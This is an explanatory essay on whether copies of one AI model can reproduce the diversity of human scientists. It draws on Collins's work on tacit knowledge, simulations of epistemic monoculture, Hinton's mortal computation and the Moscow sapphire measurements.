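# Sources of variety among human scientists, and which of them copies of one AI model could acquire

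## What scientists differ in and what copies of one model share

Scientists differ in their bodies, the laboratories where they trained, the instruments they use and the lives they have led. These differences affect which questions they ask and what they find. AI systems do a growing share of scientific work, and many of them can be copies of a single model, which all start from the same training. It is an open question how much of the variety among human scientists such copies could acquire.

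In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to a company post reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web search or a code editor, without a person prompting each step. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, meaning that it did most of a task from a short brief while a human supervised. The count of agents doesn't show how many models they ran on. If 10,000 of them ran on one model, would they differ from one another as 10,000 researchers do, or would they be more like copies of a single researcher?

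### Why the count matters

The answer bears on the claim that AI could speed up its own development. The strongest version of that claim is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Anthropic says it has not reached that stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises a paper by Anthropic that describes a milder version, in which humans still choose the direction of research while a company of 100 people does the work of an organisation of 100,000.

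That sum treats AI agents' work as interchangeable with the work of a thousand people for every employee. This is fair for some tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. There is one right outcome, so a thousand identical workers are as good as a thousand different ones. The assumption is less fair when nobody yet knows which direction is worth taking, because a thousand copies of one model might try only three approaches where a thousand people would probably try dozens.

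The best outside evidence on the speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) cautions that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

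Much of the speed-up came from employees using AI as a research assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a paraphrase by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish of METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. When AI is used this way, people still choose most of the directions and so supply the variety. The doubling is therefore weak evidence about what the agents would do if they had to find directions themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI by AI, may be hard to detect or rule out before it happens. Forecasters would need to know, among other things, whether copies add new ideas or only more hours of work.

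### The worry and the opposite hope

A workforce of copies could narrow what science studies while seeming to widen it. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) takes up Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's 2024 distinction between a "monoculture of knowers", in which people with one standpoint do all the science, and a "monoculture of knowing", in which everyone does science in the same way. Messeri and Crockett fear an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are searching the full range of possible answers while they concentrate on those that suit their tools.

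Fazelpour and colleagues then build a simulation, and its basic device shows why variety is worth having at all. They represent a team's research strategy as a row of N yes-or-no decisions, d = (d₁, …, d_N), such as whether to use a certain animal model or a certain method of screening drugs. The success of the strategy is the average of what the decisions contribute:

f(d) = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(dᵢ; S(dᵢ))

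Here φᵢ is the contribution of decision i, between 0 and 1, and S(dᵢ) is the set of K other decisions that this contribution depends on. If K is 0, a team can settle each decision separately and combine the best choices. If K is large, a change that helps in one setting does harm in another.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. A team must choose an old or a new method for each of two steps. Using both old methods scores 0.6, using both new ones scores 1.0, and using one of each scores 0.3. A team that starts with both old methods and changes one step at a time stays at 0.6, because either change lowers its score. A team that starts with one of each has an even chance of reaching 1.0. If ten thousand teams all start with both old methods and change one step at a time, they will all stay at 0.6, and adding ten thousand more like them will not raise the best score.

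In the full simulation, each agent starts from a random strategy and can change only the decisions within its own expertise, and some agents can ask an AI for advice. Uniform advice helped only when the problem split into nearly separate parts and agents relied on AI moderately. Otherwise, the community converged too early and did worse in the long run. Picking at random among several good recommendations did not widen these conditions, but advice fitted to each agent's situation helped on a wider range of problems. The agents represent human scientists, who already start from different places. Copies of one AI model working alone would lack this variety unless someone arranged it, so they could do worse than the simulated community.

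Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call the danger "cognitive monoculture" and report no consensus on how large it is in practice. They expect less of it in well-established sub-fields. They also point out that human science narrows too, because cautious funders reward proposals that don't challenge the accepted view. The fair comparison is therefore between copies of a model and scientists as they are, including their tendency to herd.

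The opposite hope is that AI will bring ways of thinking that humans lack. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, expects machines to investigate systems too complicated for unaided human science, with thousands working on a single problem. They can already search more material than any person could and track the probabilities of a great many hypotheses at once. One of his historical cases shows what such searches might find. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, although no publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome. King argues that other such links are scattered across papers that no one person can read together.

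Tomašev and colleagues judge that AI scientists are good at recombining known ideas but have yet to make profound conceptual leaps. In the same paper, they mention an AI-derived solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so that judgement may not remain true for long.

The worry and the hope can both be right, because the hope is based on comparing AI with humans and the worry on comparing the copies with each other. The first AI scientist that thinks in an unfamiliar way adds to the variety among scientists, even if all its copies think exactly as it does. Further copies may add a great deal of labour but no new way of thinking.

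### Six sources of variety

A source of variety is anything that makes researchers differ in the questions they ask, the methods they use or the results they reach. Six such sources matter here.

Bodily experience is what a person learns from having a body that feels, tires, falls ill and ages. Someone with migraines may know that light starts to hurt before the headache comes, and may think to ask patients about it when a colleague who doesn't get them might not.

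A laboratory tradition consists of the habits, standards and techniques that a research group passes on to newcomers. Groups differ, for example, in how often they repeat a measurement or when they discard a reading, and each regards its own practice as normal.

Instruments are the devices researchers use to observe the world and act on it. A cook with an oven thermometer can discover that the oven runs hot instead of blaming the recipe.

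Tacit skill is the ability to do something one has not put, or cannot put, into words, such as telling by touch when dough has been kneaded enough. In science, Tomašev and colleagues describe it as unwritten, hands-on laboratory skill, which people find hard to learn outside a professional setting.

Disciplinary training teaches a student a field's concepts, methods and standards of proof. If many people on one street fall ill, an engineer may look at the pipes and an economist at the rents.

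A person's life history is the places they have been, the people they have known and the events they have lived through. A wowho grew up with a deaf brother will notice that the fire alarm in a new building only makes a sound.

The six sources overlap. Kneading is a manual skill, and most people who have it learned it in someone's kitchen. According to Tomašev and colleagues, research taste, the sense of which problems deserve effort, is hard to teach and grows out of first-hand work on difficult problems. That puts it somewhere between training and life history. The overlap matters because an AI system could acquire only part of a source. For example, it could have a laboratory's written protocols without the reasons why the laboratory's members ignore one of the steps.

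### What copies share and where they can part

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with input text to produce output text. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of mostly human writing. Later stages adjust the weights so that it follows instructions and does tasks well. The company that trained the model can then load the same file onto as many machines as it can pay for, and all the agents running on that file are copies of one model.

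Copies therefore begin with the same reading, the same preferences among methods and the same gaps, so they can make the same errors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI scientists may favour whatever is easy to measure, because developers often train them in fields where a computer can easily score the answer. Copies do not all produce the same sentences, since the program usually picks each next word partly by chance. But their outputs still vary around one shared set of habits, whereas scientists from different traditions have different habits.

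After a model is trained, an operator can make its copies differ in five ways. The first is to give them different instructions, such as a persona, which tells a copy to act as a person with a given background or belief, like a marine biologist from Lima who doubts the standard theory. The second is to give them different tools. Among the systems that King surveys, ChemCrow connected a language model to specialist chemical software, and Coscientist combined models with document search, code execution and laboratory automation. The third is to supply different data, such as one hospital's records or one telescope's images. The fourth is to give each copy a persistent memory, which keeps its notes and records between sessions while its weights stay the same. The fifth is to train the copies further, using different material for each copy.

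Further training is the only one of the five that changes the weights, so two models trained further separately are related but no longer strictly copies. The other four change only what the model reads, so the same weights determine how each copy interprets its notes or data. Two human scientists who swap notebooks, by contrast, still interpret them differently.

Instructions are the easiest thing to vary, but rewording them seems to add little variety. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 wordings for each, and counted the distinct claims in the answers. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement* reports that all the models gave less varied information than an ordinary Google search. The search results averaged 3,110 points on the team's measure of variety, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621, according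 to Spider's Web's *Porównali 27 modeli AI. Odkryli fascynujące "ludzkie" różnice* (2026). Larger models' answers varied less than those of smaller models, though newer models' answers varied somewhat more than those of older ones. The topics ranged from nuclear weapons to K-pop and were not research problems. Rewording a question is also a much smaller change than supplying a new body of data or a year's worth of notes, so the study doesn't set a limit on how much variety other methods could add.

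### Three questions to ask of each source

Whether copies could acquire a given source of variety depends on three things, and a source can pass on one and fail on another.

Sources of variety differ in how far they can be recorded as data. An instrument's readings are data from the start. The feeling of a migraine reaches a model only through descriptions by people who have had one. Members of a laboratory could write down much of its tradition, but mostly have not. Fazelpour and colleagues face the same obstacle with fitted advice, which depends on scientists documenting the often tacit human and organisational factors that shape their practice.

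Where no record exists, a copy might still learn from its own experience after training. King's robot Adam, an earlier machine that was not a language model, showed that a machine can learn this way in at least one narrow domain. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised its probabilities based on the results. But some experience takes time that no computer can shorten. The Next Web reports two of Anthropic's examples, learning what a drug does over decades of use and turning a stranger into an old friend.

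Copies of one model can lose their differences when they share what they learn. A copy can give its whole memory file to another in seconds, which greatly helps them get work done but also removes the difference between them. Human scientists lead separate lives and share slowly and incompletely, so two laboratories can exchange papers for thirty years and remain different. In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, agents sometimes adopt the entire strategy of their most successful neighbour. When they do this more often, the community gains faster at first but explores less in the long run. An operator could keep copies apart to preserve their differences, but would then have to withhold useful findings from agents that could use them at once.

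## Theories of what can be learned without a body, a community or a separate life

Much of what scientists know has never been written down, and a language model learns mainly from text. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people see at once from a friend's face that the friend is in a bad mood, but can describe the signs only vaguely.

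Teachers can use practical exercises to pass on knowledge they cannot put into words, but Polanyi argued that the exercises work only because the pupil co-operates intelligently and catches what the demonstration means. He was answering the objection that teachers who can pass such knowledge on must be able to tell it, in a passage that Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge* reprints. For example, a doctor may show a student fifty rashes without being able to say what the dangerous ones have in common, and the student has to work that out.

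Later writers disagree mostly about whether a pupil acquires tacit knowledge just by finding patterns in examples, or also needs an understanding that comes from growing up among other people. Neural networks are very good at finding patterns in examples, so if that is enough, tacit knowledge is no special obstacle to a machine. Otherwise, more examples may not help.

### Five ways a method can fail to travel

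Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the 1970s, asks why some scientists can do an experiment when others, working from the same published description, cannot. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact but that nobody has set out, or could set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. He distinguishes five kinds, drawing on cases such as laser-building and a measurement on sapphire that Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat.

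Concealed knowledge is what the expert keeps back, to protect the tricks of the trade or because the journal has no room for it. Mismatched salience occurs because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and the expert and the newcomer attend to different ones. The expert would gladly explain but doesn't realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge is passed on by showing and pointing, because words, diagrams and photographs are not enough. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that makes the experiment work without anyone noticing that it does. Collins mentions the varnish that Stradivari's apprentices learned from him to use, whose importance was recognised only centuries later. Uncognizable knowledge is like the ability to speak one's native language in well-formed sentences without knowing how.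 People acquire it through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation.

For several of these kinds of knowledge, an AI system is in much the same position as a human newcomer. It can use a trade secret if somebody discloses it. With recordings from two laboratories, it might spot a mismatch in salience that neither group had noticed. Unrecognised knowledge is harder to acquire because people don't write down what they haven't noticed, though a sufficiently complete recording might still contain it.

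Philosophers argue mostly about the uncognizable kind, and Collins himself states the case against it. Reductionists say science will one day explain every human ability through the physics and chemistry of the body and brain. Grammar would then be like the varnish, something people did without understanding it until somebody worked it out, and nothing would be uncognizable for good. Others hold that language is irreducibly social, so no study of brains will ever explain it. Collins thinks experimenters don't need to settle the dispute, because nobody has the full explanation now or will have it soon, and as long as science develops, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them. A model that had read everything published up to yesterday would still lack the knowledge behind whatever laboratories were doing right without understanding why.

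The reductionist has some recent support. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models could infer know-how from experts' behaviour and put it into words. The paper also reports that this guidance improved decisions, narrowed the gap in scores between experts and novices, and worked better than the experts' own guidance. So an expert's inability to explain a skill doesn't mean it can't be explained. However, the test was whether the guidance helped, and guidance can help a great deal while leaving out much of the skill.

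Collins describes four ways in which difficult procedures become routine. Scientists mix, and what was not obvious becomes obvious, which makes it possible to pass on concealed, mismatched and ostensive knowledge. Researchers may later explain a habit scientifically, and it can then be taught in print. Knowledge may also stay tacit but spread through the whole field after enough visits, as a population speaks a language whose grammar nobody can state. Finally, engineers may package the experiment as a "turnkey" apparatus that works without the old skill.

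AI copies can benefit directly from printed explanations and turnkey machines, but these also make laboratories more alike. Once other scientists know why a laboratory's habit works, or have bought a machine that replaces it, the habit no longer sets that laboratory apart. Copies are therefore likely to acquire a tradition just when it stops being a source of variety. To acquire it earlier, they would need to take part in the work or have someone record it as it happens.

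### Why Collins blames society and not the body

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reclassified tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid, but someone could describe it with a little more effort. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, and collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. According to the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, while riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to understand unspoken conventions that differ from place to place.

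Collins thinks a machine could do without a body more easily than without a society. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, quotes his aim to "demote the body and promote society". Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, reports that Collins regards the body as a kind of machine, so science could in principle make its skills explicit and another machine could perform them. Collins also grants that further inquiry could make relational knowledge explicit, and thinks only collective knowledge resists this.

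Collins argues that the same movement can be a different action in different company. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares a salute with a greeting. A salute is the same movement each time, and anyone who repeats the movement has saluted, so a machine can copy it from a recording. A greeting has to change with the situation. Saying "good morning" to a colleague for the fifth time in an hour is a joke, or rude, or a sign that something is wrong. To greet people properly, a machine would have to keep up with a society whose customs keep changing. Collins calls actions like the salute "mimeomorphic" and actions like the greeting "polimorphic".

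*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) uses evidence about language to argue that the body has a smaller role in learning. Collins points out that people with severe physical disabilities learn to speak fluently, so fluency cannot depend on having done the things one talks about. He also cites his own experience. He is not a physicist, but he spent 45 years among gravitational wave researchers. He twice took part in an "Imitation Game", in which a member of one group answers questions as a member of another group would, and by his own account he passed quite convincingly as a gravitational wave physicist.

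If he is right, a copy that has never had a headache could learn much of what people with migraines know by talking with them for long enough. But an Imitation Game tests whether an outsider can answer an insider's questions. A source of variety also has to lead someone to think of new questions, and passing for an insider is weak evidence that a copy would do so.

Taber doubts that collective knowledge must stay tacit. If people can detect the cues that show what suits a situation, he argues, someone could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Driving gives his objection some support. According to Lowney, Collins argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because he took this skill to be irreducibly social. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, though they don't drive everywhere and may not understand traffic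 as a local driver does. Since machines now do a job that was supposed to need social knowledge, an argument that copies can never acquire some human skill deserves suspicion, even when its description of the skill is correct.

### What language models have and have not learned

Collins has partly moved away from "never". He thinks neural networks succeed where earlier programs failed because they come closer to what he calls socialisation, learning a group's ways by living in it. Earlier programs followed rules that humans wrote down, whereas a language model learns English from the way people use it and can in principle keep up as usage changes.

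A language model's training differs from a child's upbringing. A child learns first from a family, then at school and later in a profession. Collins speculates that the family, by using the same names for objects every day, teaches the child that there is such a thing as truth. A language model's education begins partway through the school years and includes the whole internet at once. Collins imagines a baby born able to read and given the internet instead of a family. He thinks that without guidance on what to trust, the baby would form no stable world, however conscious it was.

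Collins compares a person to a molecule whose atoms are the groups that have socialised them, such as chemists, cricketers or Protestants. People differ because each has belonged to only a few groups and missed the rest. A model has read the output of every group that writes online, and all its copies have read the same text. On this account, the copies would, if anything, need less exposure to vary as people do, with each copy kept away from different things.

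Scientists narrow their attention in this way all the time. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a competently written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They would not, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was slightly off, and the paper and its journal kept citing the same small circle of people. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small groups that trust one another, and that models have no access to these conversations.

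They concede that a model might reach similar verdicts from the written record, where fringe work leaves little trace. But new ideas leave little trace too, so a filter based on statistics alone would reject every radical innovation at the start. The physicists knew this danger, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. If 10,000 copies of a model all read the same literature, they would overlook the same new ideas.

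Georgescu and Narayanamurti observe in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that articles also almost never report dead ends, so what didn't work is remembered by technicians and young researchers, and that knowledge is partly lost when they leave. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest training one model only on what worked in a field, and another on the failures as well, to see how much a model learns from the failures. The experiment would also produce two models that differ in experience, with no special method beyond good record-keeping.

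Collins and Thorne write that "the potential is there" for a model to join experts' conversations, now that models can handle speech. A model could perhaps be placed among the gravitational wave physicists to listen, as Collins did. It would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as he does, and Collins and Thorne insist that it would need exposure to the right groups in the right order. They also call the prospect dangerous, because nobody would control what the model learned from in the way that expert groups control who joins their discussions. In his 2024 paper, Collins suggests that a machine might need something like a childhood in an ordinary family. The barrier he describes has become a list of conditions that nobody has met. If developers could meet them, they could also apprentice ten copies to ten different groups, which would be a far more ambitious version of the experiments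 that give agents separate memories.

Collins and Thorne offer little direct evidence. In April 2025 they gave 20 language models a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a player chooses one of three boxes, which hide a car and two goats. The host opens another box to show a goat and offers the player the chance to switch. Switching doubles the player's chance of winning the car. In the variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne set aside four of their replies, and the other ten people all considered that survivors might prefer the goat.

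The test is small, the models it used are now old, and "switch" is a defensible answer to a puzzle about winning a car. A deeper difficulty is that Collins and Thorne expect models to pass once people have discussed the goat in writing, and would credit those people with the success. Only success on something nobody had discussed could therefore be evidence against their view. Mathematics has supplied some candidates, including problems posed by Paul Erdős that models have solved. Georgescu and Narayanamurti attribute these successes partly to mathematics being among the most formalised and best documented disciplines.

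Collins and Thorne's theory allows for such cases, because they think computers can contribute new knowledge in fields close to what they call "hypernormal science". In hypernormal science, researchers agree so fully on assumptions and procedures by the end of a PhD that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. If they are right, copies will be most capable in fields where human scientists already vary least in their approach, so a workforce of copies would reduce that variety least there.

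Part of the dispute is about what "tacit" means. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) surveys the debate and includes a 2025 argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Davies defines tacit knowledge by a system's internal organisation. The system's internal states must carry describable content, and the same structure must be causally responsible wherever the knowledge applies. Davies himself denied that neural networks qualify. His definition doesn't mention a community, so a model could meet it and still lack what Collins calls collective knowledge.

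### When it helps that scientists differ

Even if copies could acquire different backgrounds, one could still ask whether those differences would improve their science, since many of the things that divide human researchers look like faults. The philosopher Miriam Solomon gave an answer in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She uses the term "decision vector" for anything that inclines a scientist towards one theory rather than another. The term is deliberately neutral, since the influence may be good or bad. Decision vectors include preferences about evidence, such as favouring data one has collected oneself, and influences unrelated to evidence, such as pride, loyalty to a teacher or dislike of a rival.

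Solomon's best case is continental drift. Geologists who worked in the southern hemisphere, where matching rocks and fossils on separate continents were part of their daily experience, tended to take drift seriously earlier than their northern colleagues. Where a geologist worked was not evidence about whether continents move, but it kept some people working on drift while most of the profession rejected it. Solomon concludes that one should judge a community's rationality by how its members are spread across the theories, even if each member is biased. The spread is good when every theory under pursuit has some empirical success, when the evidence-related influences favour each theory in proportion to its successes, and when the remaining influences cancel out.

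The main objection is that nobody knows how to weigh the influences. Solomon proposes a rough tally that treats them as equal, but one laureate's pride may affect where more research money goes than the mild preferences of a hundred students. Changing the weights could also change whether a community counts as healthy, even if its members' views stayed the same.

Copies would partly escape this problem, because an operator could assign 600 of them to one theory and 400 to its rival, which no ministry of science can do with people. But pride and loyalty lead scientists to a theory and also keep them working on it through years of bad results. A copy assigned to an unpopular theory will judge those results the same way as every other copy, and may give up at the same time.

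Standpoint theory makes a stronger claim, that what people can easily come to know depends on their position in society, and that people with less power sometimes see more of how a social arrangement works. An office cleaner, for example, has to know the habits of the people whose desks she cleans, but they can get by without knowing hers. Feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding developed the theory from a Marxist idea about workers. Harding concluded that research should start from the lives of people whom institutions overlook. The theorists add that people achieve a standpoint by thinking about their position, usually together with others, and that belonging to a group isn't enough.

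Critics mainly object that people in the same social position differ too much to share a standpoint. A rich woman and a poor one, or two poor women in different countries, may see things very differently. Many defenders have responded with the weaker claim that social position makes certain evidence and questions easier to come by, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them well.

Even the weaker claim is a problem for personas. A copy told to answer as a night nurse can draw on what night nurses have written. But it works no shifts and loses nothing if the ward's rota is bad, so it has no occasion to notice what nurses have not yet written about. It could still be a useful collaborator for nurses who do notice.

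### Knowledge that dies and knowledge that spreads

Human differences last partly because people cannot copy their brains. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, built an argument on this fact in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) and in later talks. What a person has learned lies in the strengths of connections between neurons, and those strengths suit that one brain and would be useless in another. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the brain dies. The weights of a digital model survive the loss of any one machine, because someone can load the same file onto another.

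The difference affects learning as well as survival. A human teacher produces sentences, and the student, whose brain is different, adjusts it until it could have produced them too. This is slow because a sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information, by Hinton's estimate. A thousand digital copies can each train on different material and work out how their weights should change. The system then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one gains from material it never saw. A single exchange can involve billions of numbers. Hinton considers this a main reason digital intelligence may overtake biological intelligence.

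The same procedure reduces variety. After each exchange all the copies have the same weights, and anything unusual that one copy learned makes up only a thousandth of the average. Keeping the copies apart preserves their differences but gives up the speed. Operators face the same choice over agents' memory files.

An operator can let copies of a model learn separately for a month, then save each one before pooling what they learned. If the pooled version goes wrong, the operator can return to the saved copies. Human scientists can recover the outlook of a dead school of thought only by reading its papers.

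### What a shared mistake costs

Two small calculations give an idea of what is at stake. The numbers are invented.

The first concerns a search in which a single success is enough. Suppose that a searcher has a blind spot with probability 0.3, and that the blind spot rules out the right answer completely. A searcher without it finds the answer with probability 0.01. If a thousand copies share their blind spots, then either all of them have this one or none of them do, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

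0.7 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.70

If a thousand searchers have independent blind spots, each succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the chance becomes

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

| Number of searchers | Shared blind spot | Independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.999 |

In a team of ten, it hardly matters whether the searchers are copies of one model or independent, because the team will probably fail either way. The difference grows with the size of the workforce. No number of copies can raise the chance of success above 0.70, a level that about 170 independent searchers would reach. Even modest variety helps a lot. Five models with independent blind spots and 200 copies each would have about a 0.99 chance of success.

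These figures depend on the generous assumptions that everyone has the same skill and the same chance of a blind spot, that attempts are otherwise independent, and that somebody recognises the right answer when it turns up. Human blind spots are not independent either, because scientists read the same journals and take the same courses. Different models do not necessarily have different blind spots, since the 20 that overlooked the goat came from about ten companies.

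The second calculation concerns averaging. If n people estimate a quantity, such as the strength of a drug's effect, their errors partly cancel in the average. They cancel less if people err in the same direction. Let each estimate have error variance σ², the usual measure of how widely errors spread, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two estimators. The average then has the error variance

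σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m fully independent estimates has error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimators that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, m is about 9.9, so a thousand estimators are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A million would hardly improve on that, since m can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. For a thousand estimators, m would be about 2 if r were 0.5, and about 91 if some source of variety brought r down to 0.01. The formula assumes that all estimators are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the average weights all estimates equally. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and copies of one model working from the same data could easily have a higher correlation.

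These calculations leave out time. They treat a community as a fixed set of searchers who never learn from one another, although real researchers constantly do. The August 2026 simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues includes this learning over time.

### A community that learns from one adviser

Each simulated community has 100 agents, linked at random, and each research strategy consists of 20 decisions. The AI can advise on the ten computational decisions, such as how to analyse the data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial. In every round, an agent copies a neighbour, asks the AI or explores by itself, and it keeps a change only if its score improves. The uniform version of the AI passes on the ten computational choices of whichever agent is currently doing best. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting a thousand times and compared the results with those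 of communities that had no AI.

Uniform advice helped on problems that split into two nearly separate halves when at least 80% of the dependencies fell within one half or the other. At 70% or less, the AI gave almost no benefit, and heavy use did harm.

Fazelpour and colleagues also counted the decisions on which each pair of agents differed and tracked the total over time. Uniform advice cut this measure of variety by 25% on average. The cut was largest when the problem split cleanly into parts, which is also when the advice helped. Losing variety need not do harm if everyone converges on something good. Uniform advice did harm partly by making communities converge too early. It also led agents to spend rounds on suggestions that didn't fit their other choices, so they explored less themselves.

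Skilled communities were more likely to end up worse off with the AI. When each agent could judge only five of the 20 decisions, the AI filled gaps in their knowledge and a small benefit remained at the end, but when each could judge 15, the early gains often turned into losses. Advice fitted to each agent worked best when agents focused their own exploration on the decisions that the AI could not handle.

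In almost every run, with or without AI, all 100 agents ended up with the same strategy. The runs varied in how long the agents kept using different strategies and in what they found during that time.

In the model, every agent knows exactly how good its strategy is and rejects bad advice at once, so a whole community can get stuck but can never share a false belief about how well it is doing. Copies of one AI model would risk sharing such a false belief.

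## Field and historical studies of laboratory traditions and tacit skill

For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow got far higher readings than physicists in the West when they measured how long a piece of sapphire keeps ringing. Both groups accepted the same theory, and the Moscow group had published its method. Collins interviewed the scientists and watched some of the later measurements in Glasgow. His account shows in unusual detail how a laboratory's habits can change what it finds.

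### Twenty years of low readings

The physicists were measuring the quality factor, Q, which is high when a vibration dies away slowly. Designers of gravitational wave detectors, which measure extremely small movements of mirrors, want a high Q because it keeps nearly all of a mirror's own vibration close to one frequency, away from those at which the waves should arrive. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

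When an object vibrates f times a second, its vibration takes Q/(πf) seconds to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The small test crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so this would take about 53 minutes at Moscow's best Q and less than seven minutes at the best Western Q.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder, five to ten centimetres long, in a loop of thread or wire and clamps the ends of the loop above it. Inside a vacuum chamber, an electric field makes the cylinder vibrate at its natural frequency. The experimenter then switches off the field and tracks the fading vibration with a laser reflected from a dot of aluminium on the end of the cylinder.

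The crystal can lose energy in several ways. The thread rubs against the sapphire and the clamp rubs against the thread, and the remaining air carries some energy away. If the hanging thread has a natural frequency close to the crystal's, energy also drains into the thread. These losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

Suppose a crystal has a true Q of 4 × 10⁸ but the measured Q is 5 × 10⁷. Seven-eighths of the energy loss then occurs outside the crystal, and even a perfect crystal would raise the reading only to about 5.7 × 10⁷. A good crystal in a mediocre suspension therefore gives repeatable readings that are too low.

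Errors in the other direction are much less likely, because hardly anything can accidentally keep a crystal ringing at 40,000 vibrations a second. This gave Western physicists a reason to take Moscow's figures seriously, but they also had reasons for doubt. One scientist told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a great deal of "black magic", and nobody in the West could rule out that Moscow had special crystals developed for military use.

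### What the visits changed

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked for a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions on it without getting above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked Moscow's notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said.

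The Glasgow physicists believed that reply, which a sceptic would have taken as an excuse, because they had seen him work. When he said that a change would make a reading worse, they made the change and the reading got worse. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and they spent 90 hours in the laboratory together in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. They got a similar result from a crystal grown in America, so special Russian crystals could not be the whole explanation. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

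The group's leader said that above all they had learned patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed a figure like that. The formula shows why he was right, since a repeated reading may mean only that the losses have not changed.

Some of his other habits made so many runs practical. The Glasgow group had been pumping out air for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved the time and accepted a pressure ten to a hundred times higher, because he could learn most of what he needed from exploratory runs without the best vacuum. He also made his suspensions as short as possible, whereas the Glasgow group had used ones about as long as those planned for full-scale detectors. A short thread has natural frequencies that are further apart and so less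 likely to match the crystal's.

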